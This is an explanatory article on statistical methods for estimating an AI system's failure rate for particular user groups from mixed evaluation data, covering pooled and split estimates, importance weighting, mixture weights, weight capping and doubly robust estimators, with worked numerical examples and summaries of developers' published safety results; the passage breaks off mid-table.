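# Estimating AI failure rates for user subgroups from mixed evaluation data: importance weighting, partial pooling, and when they beat pooled or split estimates

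## What is a subgroup failure rate, and why do pooled and split estimates miss it?

A subgroup failure rate is the share of one user group's real interactions with an AI system in which the system produces a defined bad outcome. The group might be teenagers, Hindi speakers, or women over 80 in a hospital's records, and the outcome might be a garbled transcript or a reply that encourages an eating disorder. An average over all users can hide this rate. In the best-known case, the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing gender from photographs erred far more often on darker-skinned women than on other people. Researchers use the term disaggregated evaluation for measuring a system's performance separately for each group.

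To measure a group's failure rate directly, evaluators need a random sample of the group's own interactions, each labelled as a success or failure. They rarely have one, because hardly anyone has used a new system before its release, and afterwards the conversations are private and labelling them costs money. Instead, they have data collected for other reasons, such as benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts), red-team exercises (in which testers try to make the system fail), incident reports (which reach the developer after something has gone wrong) and, at some companies, samples of logs. Each of these data sets is a source, with its own way of selecting records, and the labelled records from all the sources form the evaluation pool.

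An evaluator can estimate each group's failure rate from the whole pool or from only that group's records. Both methods are easy, but either can be wrong by a factor of five or more.

### The rate as a weighted sum

Call the group whose failure rate in real use the evaluator wants the target group, *g*. Every interaction has context features, written *x*: recorded properties such as the topic, the language or the type of prompt. The group's failure rate is then

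$$r_g = \sum_x p_g(x)\, f_g(x)$$

Here $p_g(x)$ is the target mix, the share of the group's real use that falls in context *x*, and $f_g(x)$ is the share of the group's interactions in that context that fail.

Because the target mix counts interactions, someone who uses the system fifty times a day counts fifty times as much as someone who uses it once a day. A per-person rate would weight them equally. The evaluator also has to define failure, and the definition can depend on the group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes stricter limits for users under 18 than for adults on sexual content, emotional reliance and eating disorders. The same reply to the same prompt can therefore be a failure for a 15-year-old and acceptable for an adult.

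A small invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. An assistant receives three kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts fail 1% of the time. Sensitive ones, about medication or self-harm for instance, fail 5% of the time. Adversarial ones, in which the user tries to talk the system out of its rules, fail 30% of the time. To keep things simple, these three rates are the same for every group. The target group's use is 80% ordinary, 18% sensitive and 2% adversarial, so its true failure rate is

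0.80 × 1% + 0.18 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.8% + 0.9% + 0.6% = 2.3%.

Adversarial prompts make up 2% of the group's use but about 25% of its failures. Evaluators therefore look for them, and how many end up in the data matters a lot.

The evaluator in the example has two sources, a red-team set and a benchmark, with 1,000 labelled prompts each.

| Prompt type | Failure rate | Target group's use | Red-team set | Benchmark | Both sources together |
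|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 80% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Sensitive | 5% | 18% | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial | 30% | 2% | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **2.3%** | **19.6%** | **3.45%** | **11.5%** |

The pooled estimate is the share of failures in the whole evaluation pool, and the evaluator uses it for every group. On average the red-team set contains 196 failures and the benchmark 34.5, so pooling gives 230.5 out of 2,000, or 11.5%, while the true rate is 2.3%. The error comes entirely from the proportions of each kind of prompt in the pool, since every label is correct and every prompt is a fair test of its kind. Those proportions depend partly on budget. If the red team had continued to 3,000 prompts, the pooled estimate would have risen to 15.6%, with the same system and the same users.

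### Who asks, and what they ask

Two things can differ between the pool and the target group's use, and it is possible to separate them exactly. Write $q(x)$ for the share of the pool that falls in context *x*, and $f(x)$ for the failure rate of the pool's records there, whoever wrote them. On average the pooled estimate comes out at $\sum_x q(x) f(x)$. Subtract the true rate, then add and subtract $\sum_x q(x) f_g(x)$, and the error falls into two parts:

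$$\sum_x q(x) f(x) - r_g = \sum_x q(x)\,[f(x) - f_g(x)] + \sum_x [q(x) - p_g(x)]\, f_g(x)$$

The first sum reflects who the users are, and is zero when the target group's prompts fail exactly as often as other people's in the same context. The second reflects what they ask, and is zero when the pool has the same mix of contexts as the group's use. In the example, the first sum is zero by construction. The second is −0.4 points for ordinary prompts, +0.5 for sensitive ones and +9.15 for adversarial ones, about 9.2 points in all, so almost all of the error comes from the surplus of adversarial prompts.

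The usual response to a worry about subgroups is to break the results down by group. This gives the split estimate: the failure share among the target group's own records only. If $q_g(x)$ is the mix of contexts among those records, the split estimate is off on average by

$$\sum_x [q_g(x) - p_g(x)]\, f_g(x)$$

Splitting removes the first kind of error, because only the group's own failures now count, but it doesn't remove the second. Suppose members of the target group wrote some of the red-team prompts, with the same 10/30/60 mix as everyone else. Splitting the red-team set by group then gives an estimate of 19.6%, more than eight times the true rate, and defining the group more finely doesn't change it.

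Split estimates can also show differences between groups that don't exist. Suppose two groups use the system in the same way and have the same true failure rate of 2.3%. If the first group's records all come from the red-team set and the second's all come from the benchmark, the split estimates are 19.6% and 3.45%. An auditor would then report that the system fails the first group nearly six times as often as the second. Something like this can easily happen in practice, since a developer particularly worried about one group may well commission adversarial testing for that group and test the others only on the standard benchmark.

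### Bias, variance and the anchor sample

Any estimate comes from data that could have turned out otherwise, so statisticians judge the procedure by how it would perform over many repetitions. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use the standard definitions. For an estimate $\hat{r}$ of a true rate *r*, the bias is how far the estimate lies from the truth on average, $E[\hat{r}] - r$. The variance is how much it scatters around its own average, $E[(\hat{r} - E[\hat{r}])^2]$, and the standard error is the square root of that. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the other two:

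$$E[(\hat{r} - r)^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

This follows from writing the error $\hat{r} - r$ as the scatter $\hat{r} - E[\hat{r}]$ plus the bias $E[\hat{r}] - r$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because it is a constant times the scatter, which itself averages to zero.

An anchor sample is a small labelled random sample of the target group's real interactions. It avoids the pool's bias but contains fewer interactions. In the example, the evaluator gets 60. Because they are drawn at random from the group's own use, they represent its users and contexts, and the failure share is unbiased. But its standard error is $\sqrt{0.023 \times 0.977 / 60}$, or 1.9 percentage points, on a rate of 2.3%. The chance that all 60 interactions succeed, giving an estimate of zero, is $0.977^{60}$, or about 25%. One failure gives 1.7% and two give 3.3%, and no estimate in between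 is possible. About one time in six, the sample contains three or more failures and the estimate is 5% or higher.

| Estimate | Records | Average result | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, both sources | 2,000 | 11.5% | +9.2 | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Red-team set alone | 1,000 | 19.6% | +17.3 | 1.2 | 17.3 |
| Benchmark alone | 1,000 | 3.45% | +1.15 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
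| Anchor sample | 60 | 2.3% | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The pooled estimate looks precise, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 10.2% to 12.8%, but the true rate would be far outside that interval. Collecting four times as much data from the same two sources would halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged.

The benchmark row shows that an estimate with a modest bias and little scatter can be more accurate than an unbiased one. The benchmark has 1,000 records and a mix that happens to be fairly close to the target mix, and its error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the anchor sample. But an evaluator can recognise the benchmark as the good source only by knowing the target mix, and an evaluator who knows the target mix has better options than picking the nearest source.

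Mean squared error can mislead when failures are rare. A sample of three random interactions has a root mean squared error of 8.7 points, lower than that of the pool of 2,000. Yet three interactions contain no failure 93% of the time, so the evaluator would nearly always report a rate of zero. Mean squared error is useful for ranking procedures, but a lower error does not mean that any one estimate is fit to act on.

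### Small groups are the normal case

Many narrowly defined groups have fewer than sixty records. Herlihy and colleagues use a public data set on hospital patients with diabetes to study a hypothetical system that refers patients to extra care after discharge if it predicts that they will return to hospital within 30 days. Their evaluation set has 5,000 patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age band and race or ethnicity gives 32 groups. Eight of these have fewer than 10 records, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

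Each extra attribute multiplies the number of groups while the number of patients stays the same, so even a much larger data set would only postpone the problem. If a group has six records and a true failure rate of 2.3%, its split estimate is zero 87% of the time, and a single failure raises it to 17%. Some measures have even less data to draw on. The false negative rate, the share of patients needing the extra care whom the system misses, uses only the patients who returned to hospital, so it is undefined for a small group that contains none. Harm to such a group can go unnoticed because, according to Herlihy and colleagues, evaluators tend either to leave it out of the analysis or to merge it with other small groups into a category such as "other".

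Most statistical work on disaggregated evaluation focuses on this shortage of records. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same two simple estimates, which it calls naive and pooled. The naive estimate, called the split estimate here, is unbiased but can perform poorly for groups with few samples. The pooled estimate has much lower variance but is generally biased unless the groups all have the same true rate. Its method, like that of Herlihy and colleagues, is a compromise that moves noisy group estimates towards what other groups' data would predict.

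Both papers assume that the evaluation data is a random sample from the population of interest, which is reasonable for a hospital's own patient records. Under that assumption, the split estimate is unbiased, its variance falls in proportion to the number of records, and the only serious problem is having too few records. Red-team data violates the assumption. In the running example, all groups behave identically, so by the rule in *SureMap* the pooled estimate should be unbiased, but it is off by 9.2 points. An evaluator with mixed sources has both the small-sample problem and the context problem, and a method that borrows strength from other groups' red-team results will also pick up the bias from their surplus of adversarial prompts.

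### What developers now report

Published safety results for large language models come mostly from prompts chosen to be hard. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual test suite as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts selected for difficulty, severity or adversarial character. According to the study, such suites are used both to find out how a model behaves under stress and to learn how often it will misbehave in use. They are much better suited to showing how it behaves under stress.

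Developers have a good reason to test models on hard cases. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI noted that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of disallowed content, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. Its newer benchmarks consist of real conversations on which its existing models did badly. Such a test separates good models from slightly better ones, but it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI warns of this alongside the scores: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

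OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how unrepresentative they are. On the hard prompts about sexual content, the model GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed output about 5.2% of the time. The forecast rate for ordinary ChatGPT traffic was 0.07%, lower by a factor of more than seventy. Differences in grading could explain part of that gap, but probably not much of it. Compared with the previous model, GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the hard prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, while the forecast rate rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The drop on hard prompts is small enough to be noise. The forecast rise was statistically significant, but only at the 10% level and with no correction for the number of categories tested.

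The forecasts come from deployment simulation, a method described by Williams and colleagues. They take a uniform sample of past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then labels the replies. Because the prompts are sampled from real use, the share of bad replies estimates the rate in real use. After release, the researchers compare this estimate with the actual rate.

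For categories of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from the hard prompts were correct 54% of the time, close to chance. The mix of conversations also matters. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. But their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and they trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to the choice of conversations.

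In these simulations, developers also state which population their rates describe. The traffic in the study comes from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excludes temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments, and anyone using the programming interface (API) or the coding tool Codex. Williams and colleagues say that their rates best describe this filtered traffic. The GPT-5.6 forecasts include a similar statement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' use of Codex and counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063%, against 73 for the previous model. It cautions that outside use has a different distribution. Having real estimates of failure rates for these populations is a large step forward, but the results are broken down by type of failure, and none is a rate for one group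 of users.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 pools results from 16 policy areas and seven languages into one overall rate of harmless responses to harmful requests. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (±0.73 points) through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model), and 99.53% with the instructions it receives on claude.ai. These figures are not tied to any user population. The margin covers scatter, as the 0.65 points did in the example, but not the difference between the test prompts and anyone's actual use. Most of the model's shortfall against its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, came from one policy area, illegal substances, so a different allocation of prompts among the 16 areas would have changed the overall rate.

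Failures were also about eleven times as common through the bare API as on claude.ai, so for a group that mostly uses the model inside another company's app, the product is as important a context feature as the topic. Comparisons over time have the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic reported 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 from tests in English only, and nobody can tell from the two headline figures how much of the change since then comes from the models and how much from the languages and prompts.

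Red-team results usually appear as counts of attempts and successes. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Dividing 11 by 6,500 gives 0.17%, but this doesn't estimate any user's failure rate, because the requests were repeated attempts by the same few experts on a handful of tasks. Anthropic sensibly does not report this percentage. OpenAI does report a rate for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Astra's rate was 8.5% on 1,810 curated attacks, but this is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which also differs from the share of a user's interactions that go wrong.

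Results for particular user groups are rarer, and they also come from hard prompts. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra under its rules for users under 18 in six categories, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all of them. OpenAI says these results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. They are a split estimate that applies the right standard for the group, but to an unrepresentative mix of prompts, so a parent or regulator cannot use them to work out how often the model fails a teenager. Anthropic's child safety tests cover a topic rather than a user group, and Claude.ai is open only to adults.

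OpenAI's test for gender bias tries to correct for the difficulty of its prompts. In each test conversation, the user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, then makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a fairy tale. Another model rates the answers for harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, selected to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so OpenAI divides the measured difference by 10 to approximate normal use. The test represents each group by names in prompts, not by a sample of people. OpenAI also lists limits of its original study, which used mostly English conversations and covered two genders and four races and ethnicities.

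Dividing the test failure rate by 10 attempts to estimate the rate in real use, but a single divisor can be right for only one mix of prompts. In the running example, the failure rate is 19.6% on the red-team set and 2.3% for the target group, so the right divisor is 8.5. A group whose use is 90% ordinary and 10% sensitive, with no adversarial prompts, has a true rate of 1.4% and needs a divisor of 14. Importance weights replace the single divisor with a separate correction for each context, based on how common that context is in the target mix compared with the evaluation pool.

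## How does importance weighting estimate one group's failure rate from mixed data?

With importance weights, a failure on a prompt the target group often sends counts for more than a failure on one it rarely sends. The evaluator keeps the whole pool and needs no new labels, but does need a good estimate of how often the group sends different kinds of prompts.

### From the pool's average to the group's

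The derivation takes one line. The group's failure rate is an average of $f_g(x)$ over the target mix. Multiply and divide each term by $q(x)$, the share of the pool that falls in context *x*, and it becomes an average over the pool:

$$r_g = \sum_x p_g(x)\, f_g(x) = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p_g(x)}{q(x)}\, f_g(x) = \sum_x q(x)\, w(x)\, f_g(x)$$

The ratio $w(x) = p_g(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. A weight of 2 means that a context is twice as common in the group's use as in the pool. Weighting requires overlap, meaning that the pool must include records of everything the group asks. Because the pool also contains other people's records, the evaluator has to assume that the AI fails as often for them as for the group in the same context. The running example satisfies both conditions.

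Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of contexts changes but the failure rate within each context stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the idea in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira studied model fitting and showed that, with enough data, the best weight for each observation is the ratio of target density to source density, as *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) recounts. This is the same ratio as above. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) reduces the problem to estimating the mean of an unknown function under a shifted distribution, and a failure rate is such a mean.

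For a system already in use, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes taking old labelled data, giving more weight to the kinds of record that are now more common, and computing performance on the weighted data. The weights need to cover only the divisions of the data that affect how often the model fails. In the example, each record also has a date and a length, but the failure rate depends only on the prompt type, so the weights need to cover only prompt type.

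Write $y_i = 1$ if record *i* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The plain weighted estimate over *n* pool records is

$$\hat{r}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, y_i$$

On average it equals $\sum_x q(x) w(x) f(x)$, which is the group's true rate under the two conditions. With the 2,000 records of the example, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Prompt type | Records in pool | Failures, on average | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted failures |
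|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 8 | 2 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Sensitive | 550 | 27.5 | 0.65 | 360 | 18 |
| Adversarial | 650 | 195 | 0.06 | 40 | 12 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **230.5** | | **2,000** | **46** |

Dividing 46 by 2,000 gives 2.3%, which is the true rate, whereas the pooled estimate was 11.5%. After weighting, the 195 adversarial failures count as 12 and the eight failures on ordinary prompts count as 16.

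The variance of the plain estimate, if the records are independent draws from the pool's mix, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x q(x)\, w(x)^2 f(x) - r_g^2\right]$$

which gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. About 70% of the sum comes from ordinary prompts. In practice the estimate therefore depends heavily on how many failures turn up there, and a run of luck that produced four instead of eight would lower it to 1.9%.

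The plain estimate has an awkward property. The weights average 1 over many repetitions, but in any one sample they may add up to somewhat more or less than *n*, and the estimate moves with them. This hardly matters for rare failures, since most records contribute zero whatever their weight. But suppose the evaluator estimates the success rate instead. The plain estimate of 97.7% then has a standard error of 1.9 points, nearly six times as large, and the estimated success and failure rates need not add up to 100%. Dividing by the total weight fixes this:

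$$\hat{r}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

This self-normalised estimate always lies between 0 and 1. It has a small bias that disappears as the pool grows, and its standard error in the example is again 0.33 points, whether it estimates the failure rate or the success rate. It also works when the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this form for what they call deployment-weighted scores, which weight each benchmark item by how common its subject or difficulty level is where the model will be used.

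With only a few discrete contexts, the method reduces to something much older. Let context *x* contain $n_x$ of the pool's records, with a failure share of $\bar{y}_x$. If the evaluator takes $q(x)$ from the pool itself, as $n_x/n$, then each record's weight is $p_g(x)\, n/n_x$ and the weighted sum collapses to

$$\hat{r} = \sum_x p_g(x)\, \bar{y}_x$$

The formula averages the share of failures in each context, weighted by the group's mix of contexts. Survey statisticians call this poststratification. A pollster whose sample has too many graduates does the same with education levels. Here the weights add up to exactly *n*, so the plain and self-normalised estimates agree. An evaluator with three prompt types needs only this formula and a spreadsheet.

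### Finding the weights when prompts are free text

Counting works for three prompt types, but real conversations vary in many ways at once. Ten features with five possible values each produce almost ten million contexts, and a pool of 2,000 records would leave nearly all of them empty. The evaluator could instead model the two distributions, $p_g$ and $q$, and take their ratio. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* warns that this tends to work poorly because densities are hard to estimate.

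A common alternative turns the task into classification. The evaluator collects *m* unlabelled interactions from the target group's real use, puts them together with the *n* pool records, and trains a classifier to predict from *x* which of the two a record came from. Let $\pi(x)$ be the predicted probability that it came from the target group. By Bayes' rule, the odds are the ratio of the two mixes multiplied by the ratio of the two sample sizes, so

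$$w(x) = \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{\pi(x)}{1 - \pi(x)}$$

Suppose the evaluator in the example has 500 unlabelled interactions from the group, of which 400 are ordinary, 90 sensitive and 10 adversarial. The combined data then has 1,200 ordinary prompts, a third from the group. A good classifier gives each of these a one-third probability of coming from the group, which is odds of 0.5. Multiplying the odds by 2,000/500, or 4, gives the weight of 2. For adversarial prompts, 10 of 660 come from the group, so the odds are 0.0154 and the weight is 0.06. Without the factor of 4, the plain estimate would be about 0.6% instead of 2.3%, but the self-normalised estimate would be the same.

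*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the same formula but adds a precaution called cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the records into parts and computes the weights for each part with a classifier trained only on the other parts. Without cross-fitting, a flexible classifier could memorise the records it is used to weight. It would then give each pool record a probability near one of coming from the pool, which would push all the weights towards zero.

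The classifier also has to get its probabilities right, which is harder than telling the two sets apart. Raising a predicted probability from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99, so small errors matter most for the records with the largest weights. Near-perfect accuracy in telling the sets apart is a bad sign, because it means the pool contains almost nothing resembling the group's use.

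It is possible to skip the probabilities and fit the weights themselves. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this for ratings of AI output, with a criterion called the Riesz loss. Leaving out their further adjustment for raters who drop out, the method searches for the function $\beta(x)$ that minimises

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\beta(x)^2 - 2\sum_x p_g(x)\,\beta(x)$$

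Since $p_g(x) = q(x)w(x)$, this equals $\sum_x q(x)[\beta(x) - w(x)]^2$ minus a constant, so it is lowest when $\beta = w$. The evaluator can compute both sums from samples without knowing *w*. For ordinary prompts in the example, the expression is $0.4\beta^2 - 1.6\beta$, which is lowest at $\beta = 2$.

Both methods first require turning the text into numbers. Guerdan and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each exchange into a long list of numbers, and then compress the list to 15. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) compresses to six and estimates the density ratio directly. It compares language models on medical questions, reweighting a set of clinical-knowledge questions to resemble a set on college medicine. The reweighted comparisons closely matched those from the actual college-medicine questions and differed noticeably from the unweighted ones. This is encouraging, but the two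 topics are closely related, and the paper describes the shift as moderate.

### Weighting two sources together

The formulas so far treat the pool as a single distribution. But the example has two sources with very different mixes, so the evaluator could instead compute each record's weight from the mix of its own source. Ordinary prompts make up 80% of the group's use but 10% of the red-team set, so an ordinary red-team prompt would get a weight of 8. An ordinary benchmark prompt would get 1.14. Both methods give unbiased estimates, but their precision is quite different.

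Unequal weights waste data, and the effective sample size measures how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If every record's outcome had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the self-normalised estimate would have variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted records that would give the same variance. It equals *n* when all the weights are equal.

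| How the evaluator weights the records | Records | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team set alone | 1,000 | 154 | 0.83 |
| Benchmark alone | 1,000 | 951 | 0.42 |
| Both, each record against its own source | 2,000 | 529 | 0.47 |
| Both, every record against the mixture | 2,000 | 1,163 | 0.33 |

In the red-team set, 100 ordinary prompts carry 80% of the weight, so the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 154. If the evaluator weights each record relative to its own source and then averages all the records, adding the red-team set makes the estimate worse than using the benchmark alone. Combining the two sources' estimates with more weight on the benchmark's would be better. Even with the best possible weights, the standard error is 0.37 points, and the evaluator would need to know both estimates' variances to find those weights.

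Weighting against the mixture does better and doesn't require knowing the variances. An ordinary prompt is rare in the red-team set and common in the benchmark, but its failure rate is the same in both, so there is no reason to count the red-team copy seven times as much. Mixture weighting counts both copies as 2. The effective sample size is 1,163, slightly more than the sum of the two sources' separate effective sample sizes, because the weights only have to make the combined pool match the target mix, not each source on its own.

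This problem first came up in computer graphics, where programs combine light paths sampled in several ways, and researchers there call the mixture rule the balance heuristic. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) confirms that the rule has lower variance than dividing by a single source's distribution, but it requires evaluating every source's distribution for every record. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) shows that with *J* sources, the variance is at most *J* times what the same number of records from the best single source would give. In the example, 2,000 records from the benchmark alone would give a standard error of 0.30 points, so the mixture's variance is about 1.24 times that of the best source, well under the limit of 2. A weakness of the rule is that when one source is especially good, mixing in the others dilutes it.

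A classifier trained to distinguish the target group from the whole pool produces mixture weights automatically, so the evaluator doesn't have to model the sources separately. *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2024) does essentially this with clinical trials. It pools several trials, takes a sample of patients with no recorded outcomes from an outside population, and weights each trial patient by the odds of belonging to the outside population rather than the pool.

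The effective sample size can understate the precision of the weighted estimate because its formula uses only the weights and ignores where the failures are. The formula gives 1,163 for the 2,000 pool records, but a random sample of the group's own use would need about 2,070 interactions to reach the same standard error of 0.33 points. The pool does slightly better than a random sample of its size because it contains 650 adversarial prompts, where outcomes vary the most, while the random sample would contain only about 40. Red-team data is therefore useful when weighted correctly, even though it distorts the pooled estimate. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) makes the general point that weighted sampling from a well-chosen distribution can beat sampling directly from the target.

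### Capping the weights

Large weights are risky because a single record mislabelled as a failure counts as 50 failures if its weight is 50. Evaluators usually deal with this by truncation, which means choosing a ceiling and lowering any weight above it to that ceiling. Truncation makes the estimate vary less but adds bias, because the largest weights belong to contexts that the pool underrepresents, and capping those weights leaves the contexts underrepresented in the estimate.

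Suppose an evaluator uses only the red-team set, where ordinary prompts have a weight of 8, and caps the weights at 4. The plain estimate falls from 2.3% to 1.9% on average, its standard error falls from 0.83 to 0.46 points, and its root mean squared error falls from 0.83 to 0.61. But a cap can only lower a plain estimate, and a safety figure should not err on the low side. If the evaluator divides by the total weight after capping, the average result is 3.2% instead, because the cap halves the weight of ordinary prompts, which gives the more failure-prone ones a larger share of the total. The cap then raises the root mean squared error, to about 1.2 points.

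Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, use a version designed for subgroups. They train a separate risk model for each ethnic group, borrowing patients from outside it. Members of the group keep a weight of 1. Everyone else gets the classifier-based weight, including the correction for group sizes, up to a maximum of 1:

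$$w_i = \min\left(\frac{\Pr(\text{non-member})}{\Pr(\text{member})} \cdot \frac{\Pr(\text{member} \mid x_i)}{1 - \Pr(\text{member} \mid x_i)},\; 1\right)$$

No outsider can then count for more than a member, which is sensible if the evaluator suspects that outsiders differ from members in ways the features don't record. In one set of models, the researchers discount outsiders further by multiplying their weights by a "forgetting factor" tuned on the training data.

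The rule comes from training models and needs care when used to estimate a failure rate. Giving members a weight of 1 makes sense only if their records already reflect the group's real use. That is true of the 60 interactions in the example's anchor sample, but not of red-team prompts written by members of the group. If the evaluator combines the anchor sample, at weight 1, with the 2,000 pool records, with their weights capped at 1, ordinary pool prompts drop from a weight of 2 to 1. The self-normalised estimate then averages 3.1% instead of 2.3%, an error caused entirely by the cap. Borrowing outsiders' records also gained little in the clinical study, where the separate models performed about as well as a single model that included ethnicity as a predictor.

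A gentler option, also due to Shimodaira and described in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), is to raise every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. $\lambda = 0$ gives the pooled estimate and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fully weighted one. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the example's self-normalised estimate is 4.7%, still twice the true rate. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best value depends on how severe the shift is, how noisy the outcomes are and how accurate the weights are, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. When the largest weight is 2, as in the full pool, there is little reason to soften or cap the weights.

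### Adding a model of the outcomes

Weighting relies entirely on the weights. The evaluator could do without them by training a model $\hat{f}(x)$ on the pool to predict how likely a record is to fail, and averaging its predictions over unlabelled interactions from the target group. But that relies entirely on the model. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. With *m* unlabelled target interactions and *n* labelled pool records, it is

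$$\hat{r}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat{f}(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{w}(x_i)\,[y_i - \hat{f}(x_i)]$$

The first sum is the model's prediction for the group. The second corrects that prediction by adding the model's errors on labelled records, reweighted to the target mix.

Treating $\hat{f}$ and $\hat{w}$ as fixed, and with the same conditions as before, the average error works out as

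$$\sum_x q(x)\,[w(x) - \hat{w}(x)]\,[\hat{f}(x) - f(x)]$$

Each term is the product of an error in the weights and an error in the model, so it is zero if either error is zero. Suppose the weights are right but the model predicts an 11.5% failure rate for every prompt. The weighted correction is then −9.2 points, which brings the estimate to 2.3%. If the model is perfect but the data are not reweighted, the prediction is already 2.3% and the correction averages zero.

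More often, the weights and the model are both somewhat wrong. Suppose the weight for adversarial prompts is 0.10 instead of 0.06, and the model predicts a 20% failure rate for them instead of 30%. Plain weighting would overestimate the group's failure rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the model alone would underestimate it by 0.20. The doubly robust estimate would be too high by 0.13. If the weights and the model are both badly wrong, the doubly robust estimate offers no protection. Combining the useless model with equal weights gives 11.5%, the same as the pooled estimate.

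*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on surveys that mix human and AI-generated respondents, reports a simulation of a doubly robust estimate. When the weights were wrong but the outcome model was correct, the estimate had almost no bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. When both were wrong, the bias was 0.27, the same as for weighting alone, and the intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

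Epidemiologists developed much of this for medical trials, whose volunteers often differ from the patients doctors want to treat. In *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses*, Robertson, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) give outcome-model, weighted and doubly robust estimators for subgroups of a target population, and apply them to heart patients with and without a previous heart attack. They reweight only the trial participants who belong to the subgroup. The weighted estimate here uses everyone in the pool, which gives it more records but requires assuming that the AI fails as often for people outside the group as for members in the same context.

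The product form also helps when machine learning supplies both parts. The errors of flexible models typically shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate at which the error of a simple average shrinks. Wang and colleagues show that this is tolerable as long as the product of the two errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, for instance if each shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The evaluator must fit the models on different records from those used for the estimate. With several sources, Wang and colleagues advise splitting the data so that every subset contains records from each source.

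Guerdan and colleagues tested the approach on ratings of AI conversations. They gave the outcome model an extra input, "persona" ratings, which come from a language model told to judge as a person of a certain age, race or education would. One data set uses 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a collection in which people rated chatbots. Its labelled sample leaned towards controversial topics, while the target was conversations with no set topic. Another data set uses 300 conversations from DICES, a set of safety ratings by people of varied backgrounds. The researchers varied rater dropout, the quality of the persona ratings and the size of the shift between the labelled sample and the target, with 40 trials per setting.

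| Method | PRISM: average error (scale 1–100) | PRISM: intervals containing the truth | DICES: average error (scale 1–4) | DICES: intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
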